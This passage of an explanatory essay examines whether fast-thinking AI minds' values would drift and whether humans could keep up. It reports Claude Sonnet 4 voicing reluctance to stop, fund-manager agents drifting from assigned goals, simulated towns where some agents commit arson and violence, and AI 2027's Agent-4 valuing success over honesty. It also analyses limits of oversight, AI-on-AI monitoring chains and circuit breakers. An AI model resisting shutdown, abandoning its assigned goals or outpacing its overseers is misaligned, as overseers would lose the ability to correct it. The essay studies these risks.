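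Claude Sonnet 4 tended to deny having any wish to survive when it answered at once. After long reasoning, it sometimes wrote of "a deep reluctance" to stop talking to people and helping them, though it often added that the feeling might only be simulated. The quick answer may have been a trained formula and the long one closer to the truth. Or a model that writes at length about its own feelings may drift towards the way people write about theirs. We can't tell from the percentages which explanation is right. If the model wants to keep running so that it can help people, the wish is instrumental, and its final values haven't changed.

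Gema and colleagues also found that longer reasoning can make models less accurate, which matters for the idea that we should trust whatever a mind concludes after more thought. They told models that they had an apple and an orange, added irrelevant probability puzzles, and asked how many fruits there were. The answer was always two. Claude Opus 4 was almost always right when it answered quickly, but only 85 to 90 per cent of the time after long reasoning. With five distractions, DeepSeek R1's accuracy fell from 70 per cent in its shortest answers to 30 per cent in its longest.

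In another task, models predicted students' grades from their habits. When Claude Opus 4 reasoned longer, it gave less weight to hours of study, the best predictor, and more to sleep and stress. Giving it a few examples of real students with their grades largely corrected this. A fast mind would have too few such examples because so little new information would reach it. If it reasoned about what to value the way Claude Opus 4 reasoned about grades, a thousand years of thinking could lead it to more elaborate mistakes.

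### A fund manager that forgets to sell

More experience, as opposed to longer thought about one question, is harder to give a language model, because it normally begins each conversation afresh. The nearest thing is a long task. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, put four models in charge of a simulated investment fund and gave each a goal, such as keeping the carbon emissions of its companies as low as possible. They then tried to tempt it away with news of more profitable rivals and emails from unhappy investors. They measured drift by comparing each run with an undisturbed one:

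drift = share invested as instructed when undisturbed − share invested as instructed under pressure

If an agent put 80 per cent of its budget into the right stocks when undisturbed and 60 per cent under pressure, its drift was 0.2. All four models drifted somewhat, though much less when instructed to ignore every other goal.

In the most interesting version, the agent first had to pursue profit as a means of reducing emissions later. This directly tests whether an instrumental preference can become a final value, as when someone takes a dull job to pay for their painting and ends up caring only about promotion. GPT-4o mini failed to switch back properly after only 16 rounds of trading. Claude 3.5 Sonnet switched back even after 64 rounds, or more than 90,000 tokens, though it sometimes kept a few stocks it should have sold. When runs combined this switch with outside pressure, GPT-4o mini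 usually described its goal at the end as something closer to profit.

Two further tests suggest that the agents were probably continuing whatever pattern they found in the transcript, rather than changing their values. When Arike and colleagues replaced the profit-seeking period with a single meaningless message of the same length, the agents mostly drifted much less, so length alone wasn't the cause. When they replaced the agents' own earlier replies with random strings, the agents drifted more as the strings piled up, even though random strings give no reason to value profit. Most of the correlations behind the pattern explanation were too weak to be sure of.

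The goal in these experiments also came from a prompt, so a new conversation with the same prompt would have restored it. The temptations worked best when they appealed to being helpful or avoiding harm, which developers had trained the models to care about. An agent that gave up its assigned goal to protect someone's pension may have been acting on those trained values throughout.

In *Inherited Goal Drift* (2026), Menon, Saebo and colleagues ran the same simulation and found essentially no drift over 30 rounds in any model newer than GPT-4o mini. They then had the newer models take over a fund that GPT-4o mini had already steered away from its goal. Qwen3-235B and the ordinary version of Gemini 2.5 Flash continued the drift. Versions that reasoned before acting resisted it better, but only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini reliably returned the fund to its original goal. Claude Sonnet 4.5 with reasoning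 usually identified the right goal but still struggled to pursue it.

An agent that can state its goal but doesn't act on it probably hasn't acquired a new one. In some of these runs, the models put new money into the right stocks but failed to sell the old ones, which looks like carelessness with existing holdings. Clearer instructions helped some of them. The runs are also another case in which a mind's history affected it more than how long it had been running, since 30 rounds of somebody else's decisions did harm but 30 rounds of the model's own did not.

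It takes some care to tell whether an agent's goal has changed or the agent has lost track of it. *Can Agent Memory Systems Track Evolving State?* (2026) uses the term "state drift" for cases where an agent acts on out-of-date information even though it has the current version in front of it. Suppose a user tells a shopping agent to spend up to $50, later lowers the limit to $30, and the agent buys something for $45. The agent has probably lost track of the limit, and there is no reason to think its values have changed. The study counted a failure as state drift only after ruling out other explanations, such as bad reasoning, but its main judge and a second judge from a different model family agreed only moderately about which failures qualified.

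Long work can also change a model's manner. *ContextEcho* (2026) took snapshots of the conversation at different points in 57 long programming sessions and asked models unrelated questions from each point. After hours of debugging, a model asked about its favourite programming language could give a much more personal answer than its usual cautious one. People also loosen up after a long day with a colleague, and we don't usually assume they have lost their principles. The same method would work for studying values if the questions were about lying or cruelty instead of programming languages.

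All these runs are short compared with the lives people imagine for fast minds. A run of 100,000 tokens is about 75,000 words, which a person could say aloud in a little over eight hours. A mind with s = 1,000 that talked to itself for eight subjective hours a day would produce about 35 billion tokens in a calendar year, or 350,000 times as many. A model that keeps its goal for 100,000 tokens might still lose it over a thousand subjective years.

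### A town with ten residents

A fast mind is unlikely to be alone, and values also change as people argue and live together. In *The Failure Happens Before the Drift*, Atif, Saha and Choudhury (2026) had three language models play 1,200 characters drawn from the World Values Survey, each with a particular mix of traditional and modern values. The characters held about 4,000 conversations on subjects such as trade unions and the retirement age. After each conversation, the model summarized what the character had said and whether the character's views had changed, and used the summary in later conversations.

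Only 2 to 7 per cent of the characters drifted noticeably. More than half had failed to express their assigned values in the first place, usually within their first two conversations. Someone who compared only the assigned and final values would have seen a large change and might have blamed the arguments. But each character had only six or seven conversations on average, and a model that can't play a character properly isn't a very good test of whether that character's values would change.

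Akkil, Kokku and colleagues (2026), in *Emergence World*, let their agents run for longer. They built a simulated town with more than 40 places to visit, a town hall where residents could vote on new laws, and rules against theft, violence and arson. Ten agents lived there for 15 days, keeping diaries and records of their relationships. The researchers ran the town with four different models and then with a mixture of all four:

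| Residents | Alive after 15 days | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10 | No crimes; 58 proposals, with 98 per cent of votes in favour |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 10 | Long philosophical talks; crime throughout |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0 | Violence and arson; everyone dead within four days |
| GPT-5-mini | 0 | Few crimes, but no votes and little cooperation |
| Mixed | 3 | Many votes and much disagreement |

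These outcomes differ greatly, but they don't show that any agent's values changed during the fifteen days. The Claude agents committed no crimes at the beginning or at the end. Crimes in the Gemini town accumulated at a nearly constant rate, as we would expect if the residents' attitude to crime stayed the same. The GPT-5-mini agents did little wrong before they died, and they may simply have been bad at keeping themselves supplied with energy.

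The researchers ran each town several times, and the same model produced the same general kind of society in each run. This is close to the test of starting several copies from one state, and the copies didn't diverge the way the urn model predicts. Fifteen days may be too short for small differences to grow, and "the same general kind" allows for plenty of variation. Still, these societies seem to have depended much more on which model was used than on chance early in the run.

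However, agents in the mixed town behaved differently from agents running on the same model in a town of their own. Akkil and colleagues take this as a sign that an agent's good behaviour depends partly on its neighbours. They may be right, but behaviour can change without a change in values, as when an honest person starts locking her door after moving to a rough area. Crime in the mixed town rose quickly at first and then levelled off. The residents may have learned some restraint, or there may have been fewer left to commit crimes, since seven of the ten were dead by the end.

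## Could people keep up with a mind whose values were changing?

A fast mind could change its values through argument, isolation or the company it keeps. Deutsch accepted this but wasn't alarmed, because he expected people to follow each change and answer it. In the Waking Up conversation, he thought they could do so even if they were five years behind. But people need time to notice that the mind wants something different, discuss it and reply, and the mind keeps thinking while they do.

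### Hours for an expert, months for an institution

Suppose an expert who knows the mind well can read its latest thoughts and write an answer in four hours. A team that has to meet and agree might take a week. A regulator or a company board might take three months, which would be quick for either. This is how much thinking the mind does before each answer arrives:

| Speedup factor (s) | Clock time for one subjective year | One expert (4 hours) | A team (1 week) | An institution (3 months) |
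|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 36.5 days | 40 hours | 10 weeks | 2.5 years |
| 100 | 3.65 days | 17 days | 1.9 years | 25 years |
| 10,000 | 53 minutes | 4.6 years | 190 years | 2,500 years |
| 1,000,000 | 32 seconds | 460 years | 19,000 years | 250,000 years |

If people can keep up across a gap of at most five years of the mind's own time, an institution can keep up with minds as fast as about s = 20, a team as fast as 260, and a lone expert as fast as 11,000. At s = 1,000,000, the expert would have to answer in under three minutes.

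The expert's limit is too generous, because she also has to read what the mind has written. She can read about 58,000 words in four hours. In that time, a mind with s = 10,000 that kept a diary of 1,000 words per subjective day would write another 1.7 million.

Five years may also be too strict, because most people's values change little between 40 and 50. If a fast mind's values were as steady, an institution might keep up at s = 40. But people sometimes lose their faith in a month, and a change that sudden would be too fast for an institution even at s = 10.

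Slow answers can also make things worse. Sandberg gives the example of steering a boat. If the helmsman reacts too late, he turns too far, and the boat sways from side to side. People correcting a fast mind could do the same, because they would be acting on old information. Suppose they measure how far its values have moved, and act on that figure d clock years later:

change in the gap per year = −k × (the gap d years ago)

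Here k is the strength of the correction per clock year. The gap shrinks toward zero if k × d is less than about 1.57 (half of π). Above that, the gap swings from side to side, further each time.

In the random-drift model, people had to correct a mind with s = 100 a hundred times as strongly as a human, which makes k = 2. That would close the gap in about six months. With information three months old, k × d is 0.5, so the correction overshoots a little and then settles. At s = 1,000, k has to be 20, which is strong enough to close the gap in 18 days. But people wouldn't find out that the gap had closed for another three months, and they would keep correcting the whole time. A mind that had cared too little about something could end up caring too much about it.

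This kind of correction stops working at about s = 300 with a three-month delay and at about s = 4,000 with a one-week delay. These limits are higher than those for following a mind's reasons, because people can push a number back towards zero without understanding why it moved.

### Catching a mistake and deciding what counts as one

Sandberg describes two gaps that widen as computers get faster. The cybernetic gap is the difference in speed between a computation and whoever has to control it. The ethical gap is the difference in speed between a computation and the people who set its goals.

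Suppose a hospital lets a fast AI assign its beds. The cybernetic gap is a problem if the AI sends the wrong patients home before the duty manager has opened the list. The ethical gap is a problem if the AI has one bed left and must choose between the patient who would gain the most years of life and the one who has waited longest. Somebody has to decide which matters more, but the ethics committee meets only once a month, which is eight subjective years for an AI with s = 100. A fast checking program could catch the mistakes in the list, but it couldn't make the committee agree sooner.

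The AI still has to do something with the bed. Sandberg expects more and more of these "policy vacuums", in which nobody has set a policy but somebody must act. He gives the example of nuclear missiles, which take about 30 minutes to fly between Moscow and Washington, just long enough for a telephone call between leaders. Between Islamabad and Delhi they take five minutes. Detecting the launch sooner would help a little, but the leaders mostly need time to decide whether it was an accident and what would be right to do.

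Drone pilots have the same problem on a smaller scale. As the equipment gets faster, the pilot becomes the slowest part of the system, but acting responsibly takes time. Sandberg notes that the pilot will be blamed both for slowing the system down and for any morally doubtful strike.

People also have to decide whether each change in a mind's values is a mistake. Suppose the emulated mother concludes that it is wrong to raise animals for food. She could tell her family in minutes, but they would also need to know whether to argue with her or agree. People have disagreed about eating meat for more than two thousand years. Deutsch's plan to adopt the better ideas and argue against the rest depends on knowing which ideas are better, and working that out often takes longer than learning that a value has changed.

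The mother would also hear from her family less and less compared with everyone else she talked to. The slowest party sets the pace of a conversation, so an hour's meeting with people takes a mind with s = 100 about four subjective days. In that time, it could hold a hundred meetings with minds of its own speed, each lasting one subjective hour. Even if people argued well, they would account for only about one in a hundred of its conversations. The agents in the simulated towns behaved differently with neighbours running on other models, so a fast mind's companions could easily influence it more than its overseers do.

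### Trading faster than anyone can watch

Stock markets have had a cybernetic gap for about thirty years. In the 1990s, computers that match buyers with sellers replaced the trading floors, and programs began to trade with one another. These programs took seconds to respond around 2000, but by 2010 they could trade in under ten milliseconds, so about thirty trades fit into the 300 milliseconds that a person needs to react.

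Faster trading made shares easier to buy and sell, and prices reflected news better. It also set off a race, since a single millisecond's advantage was worth hundreds of millions of dollars or more, by one estimate that Sandberg cites. A firm that slowed down to let its staff check each trade would have lost money to firms that didn't.

In October 2013, the Israeli military posted a tweet recalling the Yom Kippur War of forty years before, and the price of oil jumped. Checking whether the tweet described a new event would have taken too long. Once the price was moving, it no longer made sense for a trader to act only on the truth, because everyone else was acting on the rumour. Nobody's goals had changed, and the trading programs were doing what their owners had built them to do, but people still couldn't intervene in time.

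Exchanges deal with this by using circuit breakers, rules that stop trading automatically when a specified event occurs. In the United States, a 7 per cent fall in the main share index can stop trading for fifteen minutes. A person decides in advance what should trigger the pause, and a computer applies the rule at its own speed. This is a sensible way to close part of the gap, but Sandberg warns that a breaker responds only to events its designers described. One that monitors prices and volumes may miss a change in how different shares move together, which can come before a crisis. People who trust the breaker may then feel safer than they are.

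A circuit breaker for a mind's values would need a reliable measure to monitor, as a market's circuit breaker monitors prices, and researchers don't have one yet. Language models' choices imply exchange rates, or how much of one thing a model would trade for another, but these rates vary too much. A breaker set to trip when a rate doubled would often trip just because the model had switched from a news article to a Reddit post.

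The pause would also have to stop the program itself, which is at least possible with software. When an exchange stops trading, the traders go on thinking, but that does no harm because they get only fifteen minutes. In that time, a mind with s = 10,000 would have 104 subjective days to keep thinking.

### Speeding people up

Deutsch's main answer is that people could think faster too. He told Patel that any part of the brain communicates with the rest through electrical signals and chemicals, so a device that worked out which signals to send could do that part's job. If so, engineers could in principle replace slow parts with fast ones.

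Brain implants in 2026 are much more modest, though they matter a great deal to the people who have them. NIH's *Brain-computer device helps man speak* describes a system that Casey Harrell, who is paralysed by the disease ALS, uses at home. Electrodes on the part of his brain that controls speech pick up signals when he tries to talk, and a computer turns them into words. According to The Next Web's *UC Davis brain implant lets ALS patient speak with 99% accuracy*, he has used the 256-electrode system for more than 3,800 hours, averaging 56 words a minute, and has returned to full-time work.

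The implant gives Harrell a little over a third of ordinary speaking speed. Typing by implant is slower. One of the fastest such systems, covered in Scientific American's *Brain implant allows people who are paralyzed to type using their thoughts*, manages about 22 words a minute. Brown University (2023) reported that a woman with ALS reached 62 words a minute in a laboratory trial, more than three times the previous record. Home use and laboratory trials aren't directly comparable, but these results don't seem to show rapid progress towards s = 100.

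These devices let people express thoughts they already have, but don't make them think faster. A better connection might not help much either. Across tasks from typing to competitive video games, people handle only about ten bits of information a second, far less than a home internet line carries.

Amdahl's law gives the share of the brain's work that Deutsch's replacement parts would have to take over for a given speedup. If the parts worked instantly, a person who had half of her thinking done by them would think twice as fast. Reaching s = 100 would require replacing 99 per cent, and reaching a million would require replacing all but a millionth. Someone altered that much is close to being an emulation. At s = 100, she could follow a fast AI's arguments, but her own values would have a hundred subjective years to drift in every calendar year, and her family would have to keep up with her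 as well as the AI.

### Asking one AI to watch another

People could instead use AI systems to follow other AI systems and report back. *AI 2027*, a forecast written as a story and published by a small research group in April 2025, shows how this might go. In it, people at a fictional company called OpenBrain need several days to double-check one day of work by an AI called Agent-3. The company uses an older model, Agent-2, to do much of the checking. This keeps the human workload manageable, but Agent-2 is less capable than Agent-3. After Agent-4 arrives, Agent-3 is less and less able to understand the new model.

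Helpers of this kind could close much of the cybernetic gap. They might also resist drift better than people would, because a helper that starts afresh for every check never runs for a thousand subjective years, so its values have less time to change.

But a helper that starts with bad values will still have them after every restart, and people would have to discover this at human speed. The risk also grows with the number of helpers. To reach s = 1,000,000 in tenfold steps, people would need a chain of six helpers, each watching the next. If each has a 95 per cent chance of faithfully passing on the aims it was given, the whole chain has about a 74 per cent chance of doing so, assuming independent failures. Copies of one model would probably share their faults, so extra copies might miss the same problems.

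Helpers can close the ethical gap only if people also let them choose the rules. A helper can check whether the hospital's AI is following the rule about beds. If the helper also chooses that rule, the decision is made in time, but patients may not know who made it or why. Sandberg calls this kind of government "algocracy" and worries that people would have little reason to accept its decisions as legitimate.

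### A room where a year passes in a day

A common reply is that the physical world slows everybody down, however fast they think. Gwern's *The Hyperbolic Time Chamber & Brain Emulation* examines a room from the Japanese cartoon *Dragon Ball Z* in which two people can live for a year while one day passes outside, so for them s = 365.

Good uses for the room are surprisingly hard to find. Nobody inside can send a message or fetch anything, so a broken hard disk could spoil the whole year, and everyone would come out a year older. Programmers could come out after a day with a year's worth of improvements, but somebody would still have to test them on real customers. Medical researchers couldn't run a trial without patients. Scholars could think, but with nobody outside to criticise them they would easily pursue ideas that lead nowhere, and Gwern expects that a group shut away for a thousand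 years would probably waste its talents.

Gwern then argues that an emulation escapes most of these problems. It can write to people outside and do something else while it waits for a reply. It runs on electricity from ordinary power stations and doesn't age, so it could earn a dozen doctorates. People who doubt that speed would be an advantage may be picturing the sealed room.

The delays are still real. In *AI 2027*, copies of Agent-3 do the work of 50,000 of the best human programmers sped up thirtyfold, but the company's research goes only four times as fast, partly because other steps hold it up. Astral Codex Ten's *My Takeaways From AI 2027* points out that slow factories and regulations matter much less while the work stays inside a data centre.

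Physical delays don't slow a change in values, which can happen entirely inside a data centre. The emulated mother could stop caring about her daughter without anything being built or moved. Physical delays do slow what a mind can do about its new values, which gives people time before the worst effects, but only where those effects need something physical. A mind that wants to build a factory has to wait for concrete to set, but it could cancel a million insurance policies at once.

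Businesses can also make money by removing delays, including those caused by people. Suppose a job needs an hour from a machine and an hour from the person who checks it. If the machine becomes 100 times faster, it finishes in 36 seconds, and the person now accounts for 99 per cent of the total time. Gwern argues that the faster the tools get, the more a business gains by replacing the person.

### What forecasters expect

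People in the field expect AI to think much less than a million times as fast as humans in the near future. In *AI 2027*, the AIs think 30 times as fast as humans by the middle of 2027 and about 50 times as fast by September, so they experience a year every week. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, expects powerful AI to work at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed, though he writes in *The Adolescence of Technology* that the physical world or other software may slow it down.

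*AI 2027* takes ten words a second as the speed of human thought. GPT-5.6 Sol in its Ultrafast mode already generates up to 750 tokens a second, or about 560 words, which is 56 times that speed. Counting words is too rough a method to show that the speedup s is 56, but the figure suggests that the hardware for the forecast speeds exists.

These figures are easy to confuse with forecasts of the pace of research. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, think that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless people deliberately slow things down. They rely partly on an estimate that Anthropic now makes progress about twice as fast as it used to. But a company could double its pace by running more copies of a slow model, so the estimate is not direct evidence about s. Tadepalli (2026), in *I don’t expect superintelligence in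 2027*, replies that going from AI that can replace those researchers to AI that beats experts at everything may depend on things outside the laboratory, such as collecting data in other fields. Deutsch's astronomer faces the same kind of delay in waiting three years for a satellite.

None of these forecasts derives an AI's goals from its speed. In *AI 2027*, Agent-4 ends up caring about success and progress more than honesty because its training mostly rewarded finishing tasks, and honesty could be checked only in a few areas. Amodei asks readers to imagine a country of 50 million geniuses who can take ten actions for each of ours, then treats their intentions as a separate question. He answers it by looking at training, saying that models pick up a wide range of humanlike motives from human writing and that later training selects among them.

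A good team could keep up with a mind running at 10 to 100 times human speed, but a legislature probably couldn't. An institution that takes three months to respond can keep up only until s = 20, which falls within that range.

### How long a wrong goal stays correctable

Suppose that an AI running a pension fund has come to care more about the size of the fund than about paying pensioners, and that it needs a certain amount of further thinking and physical work before it does something nobody can undo. The time people have to stop it is

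time left = subjective thinking needed ÷ s + clock time for physical steps

If it needs two subjective years of thinking, the time left comes out like this:

| Speedup factor (s) | Nothing physical needed | Six months of physical work needed |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 73 days | 256 days |
| 100 | 7.3 days | 190 days |
| 10,000 | 1.8 hours | 183 days |
| 1,000,000 | 63 seconds | 183 days |

The formula doesn't include the AI's goal, so knowing only that the AI runs at s = 100 isn't enough to tell whether it will look after the pensioners. But if the fund's trustees meet once a month, they could easily hear about the problem three weeks too late at that speed, whereas at s = 10 they would have two meetings in which to deal with it. When the AI needs to build something, its speed hardly affects how long they have, provided that somebody notices at the start.

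The obvious remedy is to slow the machines. Sandberg doubts that governments can control the growth of technology in general, because it is too broad and too useful, but he thinks they can certainly impose specific speed limits, such as mandatory delays on stock exchanges. A limit on how fast an AI may run while it manages pensions would be another example.

The AI Futures Project, which published *AI 2027*, now recommends a much longer delay. In its *AI 2040* scenario, the American and Chinese governments put off superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), the researchers think people can't prevent superintelligence but can slow it down enough for the world to be ready. The delay would give people ten more years to work on the ethical gap by arguing about what such machines should want before anyone switches them on, though the machines would still think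 just as fast.

Sandberg expects delay to help most with problems that people solve by learning from experience, and less with those that need foresight or insight. Value drift in fast minds seems to be the first kind, since nobody has ever watched a mind think for a thousand years. Running a mind at ten times human speed (s = 10) for a calendar year would show what ten subjective years do to it, and an institution could still follow what was happening.
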